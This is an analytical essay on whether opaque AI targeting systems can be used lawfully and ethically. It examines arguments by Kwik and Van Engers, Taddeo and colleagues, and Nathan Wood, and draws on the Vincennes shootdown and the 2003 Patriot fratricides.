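The duties that apply before an attack require commanders to predict its effects. Proportionality, for instance, concerns the civilian harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause. A commander who sends the munition down a road must estimate what it will do if the traffic is heavy or the enemy parks tanks among buses. He can be wrong without breaking the law if his mistake was reasonable and he considered the information he should have had.

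Kwik and Van Engers think it unrealistic at this stage to expect anyone to analyse an algorithm when lives are at stake, a concession that considerably weakens the case for explanations. The commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will work in his situation, and predictability, meaning that he knows how its inputs affect its outputs, would probably be enough. Engineers may need explanations earlier, to find the weapon's faults and warn him about them, but he could carry out his own duties with good instructions.

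Explanations matter more after something has gone wrong. A state must do what it can to prevent a violation from happening again. Suppose the munition hits a bus. If investigators discover that the recogniser misclassified a roof rack as a gun, engineers can correct the fault in every weapon that carries the same software. The munition destroyed itself on impact, so investigators need recorded data and a copy of the network. If they can't find the cause, the next munition may make the same error.

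A state can still carry out this duty with an opaque weapon because, as Kwik and Van Engers acknowledge, it can withdraw a weapon it is unable to fix. The duty might therefore allow a state to use an opaque weapon until its first serious unexplained failure. This isn't very reassuring, since civilians would be harmed before the state discovered the problem.

States must also prosecute the people responsible for the gravest violations, and courts usually convict only if the accused knew what would happen. The International Criminal Court asks whether the accused was aware that the result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Kwik and Van Engers illustrate the difficulty with the American case of Michael Coscia, whose trading program placed false orders to manipulate prices. The court could establish his intent because of testimony that he had asked for a program that did this. If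 he had asked only for profit, and a learning program had learned to do this by itself, the court might not have convicted him.

This part of the argument doesn't show that the existing rules forbid the weapon. If nobody intended or foresaw the attack on the bus, there may have been no war crime, and a state doesn't fail in its duty to prosecute when there is no crime. The argument does give a good reason for a new rule, because opacity could leave a commander who never asked what his weapon might do safer in court than one who did.

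### How strong the conclusion is

Kwik and Van Engers state their conclusion more firmly in some places than in others. In the abstract, they write that using fully opaque AI "could violate international law". In the introduction, they say that fully opaque AI, with no degree of interpretability, is inconsistent with states' obligations. In the final section, they write more cautiously that many duties become "difficult if not impossible" to fulfil, and that "an argument could be made" that no state can use such a weapon and fully comply. But in the last sentence they say it is clear that a state would break the law if it gave up all interpretability for better performance.

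The cautious wording fits their reasoning best. They point out that no rule expressly forbids opaque AI, and showing that a duty is hard to carry out doesn't show that it is impossible.

The argument's scope also depends on what counts as "fully" opaque. The paper mentions a distinction between strong black boxes, which are completely opaque, and weak ones, which let people roughly rank how much each input matters. LIME or SHAP will produce such a ranking for almost any classifier. If any ranking were enough, hardly any weapon would count as fully opaque, and the argument would rule out almost nothing. To have much effect, the argument would have to require a faithful ranking that helps people predict what the weapon will do or find its faults.

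*Performance or Explainability?* (2023), a follow-up by the same two authors, is more useful to someone who has to choose a weapon. It argues that the law sets minimums for both performance and explainability, and that once a weapon meets both, performance should come first. The Asser Institute's *Performance or explainability?* (2024), which summarises their work, says that lower performance means more errors, while lower explainability makes it harder to hold users accountable for them.

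Suppose three recognisers label 97, 94 and 90 per cent of test vehicles correctly. Engineers can't find the causes of the first one's errors, can find most of the causes of the second one's, and can follow the third one's entire computation. If 90 per cent is accurate enough and finding most of the causes is explanation enough, the law rules out the first recogniser and favours the second over the third. The state has to give up three percentage points of accuracy to reach the minimum of explainability, but it shouldn't give up another four for an explanation that the law doesn't require.

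This answers the question of how much accuracy to sacrifice more clearly than any official text does. But it doesn't give numbers for the minimums, and a state that wants the most accurate recogniser will be tempted to set the minimum for explainability very low.

### Performance and inner workings

Many soldiers and lawyers would object that the law has always judged weapons by what they do, never by how they work inside. An artillery officer doesn't have to understand the chemistry of a fuse. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated the M-87 Orkan, a rocket fired at Zagreb, as indiscriminate because nobody could direct it at specific targets there, which was a judgement about where the rockets would land. One of Kwik and Van Engers' own examples also supports the objection. A machine that fires poison darts is illegal because of the darts, and the same AI would be acceptable, on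 this point at least, if it fired ordinary bullets.

The best reply is that reviewers have always relied on knowing how weapons work, but with older weapons this knowledge was so easy to get that nobody had to ask for it. If engineers test a rocket at 20 and 40 kilometres, they can use physics to predict roughly what it will do at 30. If they test a recogniser in summer and winter, it may still fail in autumn because it had been using the colour of the leaves. Unless somebody can explain what the recogniser responds to, its reviewer has no theory that connects the tests to conditions nobody tested. Reviewers need such a theory even if the law is concerned only with performance, because they have to judge how the weapon will perform in places where nobody has yet used it.

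This supports a weaker version of step 3. Opacity removes one way of predicting what a weapon will do, but an armed force may be able to make up for it with trials. An opaque network that aims a ship's gun at incoming missiles over the open sea might be predictable enough, because very few things approach a ship at that speed. A city contains far more kinds of object than anyone could test the same network on. An opaque weapon is therefore unlawful when its users have no other adequate way of knowing what it will do where they mean to use it. That condition is harder to apply than a ban on black boxes, but Kwik and Van Engers' reasons support it better.

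### When the software only advises

The weapons-review part of the argument mostly doesn't apply to decision support. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that an autonomous weapon is subject to the rules on weapons because it applies force itself, which decision-support software doesn't. Article 36 also covers new "means or methods of warfare", which might include some targeting software, but a state could read those words narrowly and never review the analyst's recogniser.

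The duties before an attack apply much more readily. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, argues in *Targeting in the Black Box* (Lieber Institute, 2024) that a commander can hardly do this without knowing what information led to a recommendation and how the system weighed it. Human Rights Watch states more categorically that fielding a system with insufficient understanding of its behaviour "precludes compliance" with the law.

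Sullivan's point doesn't hold for every recommendation, because an analyst depends on the system's reasons only when she has no independent evidence. If she can see for herself that a vehicle is a tank, she has verified the identification, whatever features the network responded to.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, offers a more practical account of the duty to verify targets, treating verification as reducing the share of proposed targets that are really civilian. A force can do this when choosing the software, when deciding which features should count and how high a score to require, and when a person checks the result. *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, an article on Völkerrechtsblog, similarly argues that the duty includes making sure the AI is accurate and reliable.

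Wolf doubts that a person could retrace how a complex system reached its answer in the time available. He thinks she could more realistically ask whether the target looks right, or check something the software didn't use. If the software identified a vehicle from pictures, she might check whether the vehicle is sending military radio signals.

On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs the burden on the military. This test can help decide when the law requires an explanation. Suppose the recogniser flags 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are civilian. Analysts catch 20 of those errors without explanations and 50 with them, but the explanations add two minutes to each check. The force therefore spends about 33 extra hours to remove 30 more civilian vehicles from its list. It would be hard to argue that the extra work outweighs that benefit.

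If only 10 of the 1,000 vehicles are civilian, analysts spend the same 33 hours to remove just three more. A commander might call that infeasible in the middle of a battle, though most people would think saving three vehicles full of civilians is worth a few days of analysts' work. If the explanations only make analysts more confident, as they did in some of the experiments, they save nobody, and the legal duty to verify gives no reason to require them.

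Proportionality is a different kind of problem because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Sullivan grants that AI may estimate civilian harm very accurately. But the value of destroying a bridge depends on plans that may have changed that morning. He quotes Germany's view that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible. According to the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023), the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock also concludes that these systems can't yet make the value judgements the rule requires.

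If the software predicts four civilian deaths, an explanation is useful because the commander can check which buildings it counted and what time of day it assumed. But even a perfect explanation isn't enough if the software labels the attack "proportionate", because the law requires the commander to judge that himself, and he hasn't done so if he only finds the software's reasons plausible.

With decision support, a person can finish verifying a target before anyone fires. Sari argues that this is impossible for an autonomous weapon sent to find targets of a certain type, because the duty to verify concerns the particular object attacked, and nobody knows at launch which object that will be. Part of the duty is to assess how reliable the information is. For an autonomous weapon, people have to do much of this in advance, when they decide what score is high enough for an attack.

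After an attack based on software's advice, investigators can at least find a person who approved it. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, warn that this person's role may be only nominal. They ask whether the programmers, procurement officers, operators, commanders or superiors are criminally responsible when AI leads people to make a targeting mistake. An analyst who approved a wrong target because of a score with no explanation can reply that she had no way of knowing better, and this excuse is stronger the less the software showed her. The opposite danger is that her superiors blame her because her name is on the approval.

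### Care, blame and justification

A weapon can be lawful and still wrong to use. *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence* (Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues, 2021) proposes five moral principles, including "just and transparent systems and processes". Under this principle, AI must not discriminate unduly or lead to breaches of just war theory, the body of thought about when and how people may fight. To prevent this, both the AI and the procedures around it must stay transparent so that people can trace mistakes, decide who is responsible, and challenge the result. The paper links transparent systems to explainability and transparent procedures to traceability. It also calls for ethical audits and scrutiny of outside suppliers by independent bodies.

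The principles don't cover what the paper calls kinetic uses, which range from software that helps to identify targets to autonomous weapons. This excludes the munition, and also the analyst's recogniser if her unit uses it for targeting. But Taddeo and colleagues hold that the ethical requirements for less dangerous uses also apply to more dangerous ones. It would be odd to require explainability in a tool that manages spare parts but not in a weapon. Their reasons for transparency also suggest three moral arguments about weapons, based on care, blame and justification.

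The argument from care is that a soldier needs good grounds for believing a target is legitimate. Just war theory permits some civilian deaths that soldiers foresee but don't intend, but Taddeo and colleagues note that this permission has strict limits, including the duty of due care. A gunner who fires at a shape in the fog acts wrongly even if it turns out to be a tank. Someone who launches a munition without knowing how it identifies its targets may seem to act wrongly in the same way.

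But performance can also provide good grounds. People rely on thermometers without knowing how they work, and a recogniser that was right in 97 of 100 trials gives a commander better grounds than the gunner had. Those grounds weaken as conditions differ more from those of the trials. Care therefore requires either an explanation or a record of reliable performance in very similar conditions.

The argument from blame is that people deserve blame only for what they knew or could have known. Taddeo and colleagues want to hold decision-makers responsible through the chain of command, but think this is fair only if they understand how a system works in its context, how robust it is and how it might surprise them. For harm that results from many separate actions, none wrong in itself, they propose "faultless responsibility", which holds everyone involved responsible whatever they intended and should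 make them more careful. The nearest legal equivalent is strict liability, which Kwik and Van Engers report that several writers reject for the military.

A commander can, it seems, be blamed for a weapon's mistake even if nobody can explain it, which answers the claim that opacity leaves nobody responsible. If testers told him that the munition picks the wrong vehicle 3 times in 100, he accepted that risk when he launched it. If nobody could tell him the error rate, he can be blamed for launching it without knowing.

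But it makes him responsible only for taking the risk, and people will also want to know whose fault the attack on the bus was. Perhaps a developer left buses out of the training pictures, a reviewer skipped the trials in towns, or the commander ignored a written limit. Records can show that all three happened, but they may not show which of them caused the attack. To find that out, investigators need to know why the recogniser failed. Taddeo and colleagues similarly write that traceability without transparency is "very limited".

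The argument from justification is that attackers should be able to justify their actions to the people they attack. This is roughly what the philosopher Thomas Nagel meant when he argued in 1972 that even enemies in war are owed a kind of respect. Taddeo and colleagues cite him when describing the worry that autonomous weapons break the relationship between opponents and so undermine the dignity of the people they target.

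Armies have never explained themselves to the people they shell, and Nagel's idea can't require them to do so in advance. But gunners can usually say what they were aiming at and why it was a military target. An operator who can say only that the vehicle scored 0.91 hasn't given a reason of this kind. Adding that the weapon is right 97 times in 100 doesn't supply one, because that describes the weapon's record rather than anything about this vehicle that would make it right to attack.

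Wolf distinguishes features that make a person a lawful target, such as belonging to the enemy's armed forces, from features that only indicate that he is one, such as wearing their uniform. A justification has to lead back to the features that make him a target. Both sides understand how a uniform connects to those features, but nobody understands how thousands of pixels do unless an explanation translates them into something like a gun or a turret. The explanation needn't describe the whole computation. "We were attacking tanks, and our munition mistook your roof rack for a gun" would be a decent account, if it were true.

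Unlike the arguments from care and blame, this one would still apply to a weapon that almost never made mistakes. But it doesn't justify giving up much accuracy. A woman who lives beside the road would surely prefer the munition least likely to kill her, even if its makers could never explain its mistakes, to an explainable one that kills three times as many of her neighbours.

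## The argument that trained handlers matter more than explanations

An opaque weapon may be acceptable only when its users have some other good way of knowing what it will do. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Nathan Wood proposes relying on a person who has trained with one particular system for so long that they can tell when it is likely to go wrong. He calls this person a handler, the word for a soldier who works with a dog. Wood wants engineers to have as many explanations as possible, but he thinks they do little for the people who take a system into battle, and that an armed force that relies on explanations may neglect training that would help more.

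### Weapons that need no explanation

Wood first argues that the problem is smaller than it looks, because many autonomous weapons contain no AI. His examples include anti-radiation missiles, close-in guns, and anti-tank munitions that find heavy vehicles by sound, radar or vibrations in the ground. Soldiers' training already covers what they need to know about such munitions, which is when they work and when they don't. Knowing why might help soldiers learn faster, but they don't have to be engineers to recognise situations likely to cause an accident. Other weapons use AI so simple that people can follow it without special methods.

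This part of the argument applies to a shrinking share of new systems. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) describe the kinds of AI now spreading through critical fields as opaque in practice and in principle.

Even then, Wood argues, opacity may be harmless. His example is AlphaDogfight, a DARPA competition in which AI pilots reliably outperformed humans in several areas of close-range air combat. These programs are almost certainly opaque, but he thinks a fight between jet fighters leaves little room for targeting mistakes. That seems right about how the aircraft flies, because by the time a dogfight starts, somebody has normally established that the other aircraft is an enemy fighter, and the program only has to outmanoeuvre it. Judging whether an approaching aircraft is a fighter is much more dangerous, and the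 main accident Wood discusses was a mistake of this kind.

### Explanations in combat

Wood's argument about weapons that are both opaque and dangerous depends on the human's role in operating them. If the human is off the loop, nobody can read an explanation while the weapon operates, and Wood doesn't think explanations prepared in advance would help much. The weapon's behavior may depend on factors such as the angle of approach, the temperature and the light. A full list of the relevant factors would be too long to use, and a shorter one might omit the combination that matters.

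Wood is right that nobody can preview every decision, but engineers can turn what they learn from explanations into a simple limit on use, such as a ban on launching the munition over snow. Wood would call this help for designers, but it also helps the person who launches the munition. His objection also applies to handlers. Once the munition has lost its radio link, its handler can't watch it for signs of trouble, so her knowledge of it can only help before launch.

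When a human is on or in the loop, they can read the system's explanation, but Wood worries about how it will affect them. A sparse explanation may leave out whatever the system got wrong, or mislead like the heat maps of the husky. A detailed one takes too long to read in combat and may require soldiers to also be computer scientists. Even an explanation of sensible length can create false confidence if a soldier who has seen the system perform well starts treating its explanations as justifications. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood adds that people may trust a system more if it gives no explanations than if it gives bad ones, because without an explanation they remember that they have to judge for themselves.

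He also expects explanations to mislead whole organisations. Commanders may assume that someone trained on one explainable system can operate any similar one, or that a thoughtful person who reads the explanations needs no special training. Explainability would then become a formality before deployment. The experiments on overreliance support his worry about individuals, though not in every task. He offers no evidence for his prediction about organisations, but it is believable for any force short of instructors.

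### War dogs and Buddy

Wood compares opaque military AI to a combat assault dog. The dog trains for a long time with one soldier and becomes very predictable, but it still acts by itself and sometimes does something unwanted. Nobody can look into its mind. Its handler makes up for this by knowing when the dog is likely to misbehave and keeping it on the leash. An animal psychologist may know far more about why dogs do things, yet predict this dog's behaviour less well than the handler does. Wood thinks good training and testing can likewise make opaque military AI generally, but not perfectly, predictable.

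Wood illustrates the point with his own dog, Buddy, who sniffs in six different ways. One means that Buddy is looking for a place to relieve himself, another that there might be food, and another that there definitely is food and he is trying to reach it before Wood does. In that last case Wood has to leash him at once, because some human food can kill a dog. Wood could tell a stranger that this kind of sniffing is faster and more frantic, but the stranger could reasonably ask what it is faster and more frantic than.

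The argument is right that an analyst learns little from a heat map or a score of 0.91 until she has seen hundreds of them and knows what is normal for this recogniser. But that is a reason to give explanations to people who know the system well, not to do without them. Wood largely accepts this in a footnote to his 2026 paper. He writes that explanations could help a handler who knows the system make better predictions but could also dull her intuitions, and that only research on real teams can show which happens.

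Wood damages his argument more in another footnote, where he concedes that trust built on familiarity may not make predictions accurate, that pet owners aren't always better at predicting what their animals will do, and that a handler also needs some technical knowledge. If so, a handler might feel sure of a weapon without being right about it, which is the fault Wood finds in people who read explanations.

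The same paper describes what a handler would do over a system's life. She takes part in its training, finds out what data it learns from, watches its mistakes, and tries to trick or break it. Wood compares a force that skips this stage to someone who buys a trained dog and expects it to obey a stranger. In the field, the handler decides whether it is safe and lawful to "take off the leash", and must refuse if it isn't. Afterwards she helps the technicians find faults and has a say in any retraining. She also answers for what the system does, as a dog handler does for a bite. This is Wood's reply to people who fear that nobody will be responsible.

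Wood admits that machines differ from dogs. A fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while AI fails because of programming errors, jamming, or bad or poisoned data. Soldiers can also become too fond of a machine they ought to be willing to lose. He cites one soldier who tearfully asked a repair shop to put "Scooby-Doo", a bomb-disposal robot, back together, and another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. He suggests pairing the handler with the software, which can move to a new drone when the enemy destroys the old one.

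Wood says less about a difference that matters more for prediction, which is that dogs give visible signs of fear. A frightened dog's ears, tail and breathing change, and people have lived with dogs long enough to read these signs. A neural network that is about to mistake a bus for an armoured carrier may behave exactly as it does when it is right. Wood accepts that handlers of AI will need different cues, but he doesn't say what they are. The obvious candidates are a low confidence score, a warning that the scene is unlike the training pictures, or a heat map that highlights the wrong part of the image. Somebody has to build these into the system, and at least the heat map is an explanation.

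Wood also compares AI with human soldiers, whom commanders trust because of their training and record, without being able to see how they reach decisions. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that opacity alone makes a system unusable. But a commander can ask a soldier what he would do at a crossroads full of buses, and can usually assume that the soldier knows what a bus is. A thousand copies of a network may also all make the same mistake at once, which soldiers seldom do. Wood himself distinguishes trust in performance from moral trust, and doubts that an AI could be sincere, which is part of what we trust in people.

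### What went wrong on the USS *Vincennes*

Wood's main evidence is an accident on 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, an advanced system that combines radar, computers and anti-aircraft missiles. Wood blames failures of teamwork, both between the crew and their machines and between military units, rather than opacity or a poor understanding of the processes built into Aegis. He believes better communication would have prevented the disaster.

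The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used data tapes from the *Vincennes* to reconstruct what the crew could have seen on their consoles. The airliner took off 27 minutes late from an airport that Iran's air force also used, and flew towards the ship while it was fighting Iranian speedboats. The missiles hit the airliner about seven minutes after takeoff. The captain of the *Vincennes*, William Rogers, had known of a possible threat from the air for less than four minutes when he decided to fire.

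The first serious mistake was identifying the airliner as a fighter. Aircraft carry equipment that answers radio queries with a code, and some kinds of code are only for military use. An operator on the *Vincennes* selected the airliner on his screen as it left the airport, but for almost 90 seconds he left his equipment listening at the distance where he had first pointed it. The weather was carrying radio signals unusually far, and he briefly received a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground. The Americans associated that code with Iran's F-14 fighters, so he announced an F-14. The ship's main computers received only the airliner's own code, which was of a type that both civilian and military aircraft use.

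The second mistake was about altitude. Shortly before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, although his own console showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that under stress he had unconsciously made the data fit what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty thought he might also have confused altitude with distance, which was falling. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence passed the report on without checking the readout in front of him. The airliner was still climbing when the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet.

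So far the record supports Wood's argument. Aegis worked as designed, its data were accurate, and Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computers alone. But Kahn and colleagues oversimplify when they say the crew overruled the computer. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his endorsement of the inquiry that Aegis couldn't identify types of aircraft, so people had to work that out from the altitude, speed and codes.

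Wood also has a point about communication between ships. In *The Fog of War*, the navy's chief historian, Cox (2018), writes that the captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, judged the aircraft to be an airliner but didn't report this because he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, he had noticed that the aircraft wasn't behaving like a combat aircraft. But speaking up might not have been enough. Someone on the *Vincennes* jumped up and told Rogers that it was possibly a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this, and the engagement went on.

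Wood's claim is weaker where he denies that anyone misunderstood the system. The false F-14 report arose because the operator's equipment didn't follow the aircraft he had selected, and he either didn't know this or forgot it. Fogarty recommended finding a way to make the equipment follow the selected aircraft automatically and reviewing how the navy trained its operators. He also asked the navy to consider adding real-time altitude to the large screens that Rogers and his senior officers used. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators.

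Cox describes another possible misunderstanding. Aegis first labelled the airliner track 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the *Sides* was using. The computer reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending towards an aircraft carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, his crew correctly replied that it was descending at 450 knots, but he thought they meant the airliner.

The Department of Defense inquiry rejected the idea of a mix-up in the data link, on the grounds that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. This doesn't quite rule out Cox's account, which concerns the reuse of 4474. The inquiry's timeline shows a crew member briefly selecting 4474 a minute or two before the launch, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Some of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at about 445 knots, although its real speed was about 380. Cox's account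 therefore seems plausible. If it is true, the crew didn't know what their computer had done with a number, which is a simple case of opacity.

No neural network was involved, so methods such as LIME or SHAP would have had nothing to explain. But the officers would have had a reason to doubt the F-14 label if a note on the screen had told them that it came from a single reply, received near the airport and never repeated. Such a record of the source and history of a piece of data is called provenance. It might not have saved the airliner. Crowe thought the crew would have treated an unidentified aircraft in much the same way, and that the correct altitude probably wouldn't have been decisive. But General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal.

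The crew's training also poses a problem for Wood's argument. They had spent a full year training with Aegis, including simulated combat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*. A false report reached the captain partly because the air-defence adviser believed the petty officers. He said he had worked with them and found them reliable. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said.

Wood could reply that this was familiarity with colleagues, and that the crew had trained for the wrong conditions. The navy had sent the ship to the Gulf at short notice, so it missed two of the usual preparatory exercises, and it had never been in combat. One officer in the air-defence team hadn't finished qualifying for his post. Fogarty wanted future exercises to include simulated airliners mixed in with the attackers. These facts support better training, but the large screen didn't show altitude,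 and training wouldn't have changed that.

### Judgement as a limited supply

Rogers turned the firing key himself, so there was a human in the loop. Wood and Rebera explain why having one is still valuable. In their example, an opaque recogniser flags an unarmed person as a threat. If it only advises, a guard can look at the video, see that the person has no weapon, and do nothing. If the same recogniser is in an autonomous weapon beyond radio range, there may be nobody who can stop the attack. They accept that a human in the loop may lack the time or understanding to intervene. Rogers could have held fire but acted on false information. The guard is less likely to make that mistake, mainly because she can see the person for herself.

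Their remedy is practical judgement, an experienced person's ability to see what matters in a situation without following a rule. For instance, software may correctly identify an enemy soldier, while a person notices that the soldier is bathing and hesitates to kill him. An explanation of why the software identified him as a soldier wouldn't prompt that hesitation.

Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a resource that fatigue and stress use up. By default, a commander should not use an opaque system. She should use one only if she expects to run out of judgement before she has made all her important decisions, and only after considering simpler systems and help from subordinates. Suppose an enemy is massing forces and she can cope for now, but not with a second front. If one opens, she might let an opaque system fire at incoming missiles so she can keep thinking about everything else. This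 default is stricter than anything in Wood's 2024 paper. It also gives explanations a modest role, since they can help her decide what limits to set.

Some of Wood and Rebera's advice is doubtful. They hold that a commander who has delegated decisions to such a system should have almost no judgement left by the end of the day, since otherwise she delegated too much. But a commander with nothing in reserve can't deal with a surprise, and exhausted people are often poor judges of how exhausted they are. Wood and Rebera also rely on superiors to take decisions away from people unfit to make them, which works only if the superior can see what is happening. In 1988 the admiral above Rogers approved his plan to fire if the aircraft didn't turn away, and told him to warn it first, but the admiral had no usable live data to check whether it was an F-14.

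### Whether anyone can get to know a weapon in time

A dog handler has years with the same animal, while a force may replace a model within weeks. Wood and Rebera themselves note that developers may retrain a system before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. The effect on familiarity is easy to underestimate. If a fault appears in a share *p* of encounters, the chance that a handler sees no example of it in *n* encounters is

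(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the recogniser makes a certain mistake once in 100 encounters, a handler who has watched 50 encounters has a 61 per cent chance of never having seen it. She needs to watch about 300 to bring that down to 5 per cent, which takes a month at ten a day. A force that installed a new model every month would replace each version just as she reached that number. Much of her experience may apply to the new version, but she can't tell which part without testing it.

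Wood's best reply is that forces should adopt new versions more slowly. If handlers take part in retraining, as he proposes, they can learn what has changed, and a force can keep the old version in service until the handlers are ready. This is sensible but conflicts with the Pentagon's current push to field new models quickly. Engineers could also compare explanations from the old and new versions and tell handlers where they differ.

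A handler who has learned how a network behaves knows what to expect from every munition that carries the same version. This helps because a munition is destroyed when it hits its target, so she can't get to know it through repeated use. But every copy also has any fault she missed. Unlike a dog's misbehavior, which hurts the people near it, such a fault could lead a thousand munitions to make the same mistake on the same day. Wood proposes supervising networked systems more closely. This is hard when munitions have lost their links, so a force may need to limit how many it launches at once.

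Wood's 2024 argument also openly assumes that armed forces act in good faith, reviewing their weapons under Article 36 and setting them to avoid false alarms even if the weapons then miss more real targets. Outsiders can't assume this. A careless government could call an ordinary operator a "handler" after a few hours of training, just as it could add a useless heat map to a weapon and call it explainable. Wood can fairly reply that he is describing what a responsible force needs, and that no method makes an irresponsible one safe. But then his argument gives other countries no reason to stop demanding explanations that they can check.

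Wood's other assumption is that weapons don't keep learning in the field, since such learning can cause much deeper unpredictability. This is an odd assumption for an argument about dogs, which never stop learning, so their handlers have to keep up. A handler might notice gradual changes in a drone she flies every day. She could not notice changes in munitions that occurred after launch, so a force that wants to rely on handlers should probably forbid that kind of learning.

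The hardest problem is how to check a handler's intuition. Wood values the "gut feelings" of people who know a system well, and thinks they are faster than checking explanations. But if a munition hits a bus, an investigator will want to know why its handler thought the road was safe. "It felt right" would be an honest answer, but it wouldn't help her. She would be unable to inspect the reasoning of either the system or the handler, and the handler would have a strong interest in being believed. A superior who wanted the attack could also have pressured the handler, and it is easier to argue someone out of a feeling than out of a written finding.

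Wood's comparison with dogs and soldiers suggests a partial reply, that we can test intuitions without being able to explain them. A handler could take the prediction test suggested earlier for a munition's assessors and record how sure she is of each prediction. If she is usually right, and her doubts mostly come before real failures, we have some reason to trust her judgement in those conditions. If she does no better than a newcomer with the manual, her feeling of familiarity is no reason to trust her predictions more than the newcomer's. Giving half the handlers explanations too would show whether explanations improve or worsen their predictions, which is the research Wood calls for in a footnote.

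An analyst could run the same test on her software during ordinary work, because she can check many of the recogniser's labels against other evidence and learn from its mistakes before anyone attacks. The handler of an autonomous munition has to learn about its mistakes in trials, which may omit the conditions she most needs to know about because nobody thought of them.

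## Patriot in 2003 and drones that attack without a radio link

Patriot, the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles, had been in service for 19 years when its batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its computer used rules written by programmers to distinguish missiles from aircraft, so engineers could have explained any label. But the crews who acted on the labels had no good way to notice that they were wrong. Small drones in Ukraine now make the problem harder, because they learn to recognise targets from examples and often nobody is watching when they attack.

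### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003 a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to a coded radio signal used to identify friendly aircraft. These hostile missiles included anti-radiation missiles, which threaten Patriot's own radar. The criteria for identifying them were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

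The crew saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They queried it and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed the label as the aircraft's path changed.

The missing reply was weak evidence, but the crew couldn't know that. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew less than they should have about what else was in the sky.

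The inquiry describes the crew as fully trained, and says that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats, but not the specific threats from Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

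A faithful explanation could have fitted on one line: "descending, heading towards you, no reply to encrypted query, second code not checked". The last item would have given the crew a reason to call the neighbouring battery, which they could reach by radio. But the other items fit a missile, and people trained to trust the system might have found them convincing. The crew would probably have benefited more from learning beforehand that a friendly aircraft coming in to land with a transponder that isn't working can meet the criteria for a missile. The inquiry's summary doesn't say whether anyone had told them this, but it seems unlikely, given how little attention their training paid to false alarms.

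### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before it fired again. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, later led the Army's study of the human causes of both accidents.

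On 2 April 2003, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the ballistic missile and locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was 30.

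An explanation of why the computer had reported a ballistic missile might have exposed the false track. But the officer also needed to know what his order would do, and Hawley writes that he either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot. A warning on his screen that any ready launcher would fire at once might have prevented this failure of predictability. The accident supports Wood's view that the people who use a weapon mostly need to be able to predict what it will do. The officer was working with an arrangement only days old, so the accident also shows how a sensible precaution can make a familiar system less predictable.

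Accounts of the crews' conduct conflict. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the official summary found that two batteries misidentified the aircraft and soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but it didn't include the cause of the misidentifications. Hawley maintains that the crews in both accidents did what they were trained to do. The summary has too little detail to settle the matter.

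Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 against relying on automatic mode. Engineers had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to mistake for missiles. Over Iraq, many friendly aircraft were flying. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged in 30 days.

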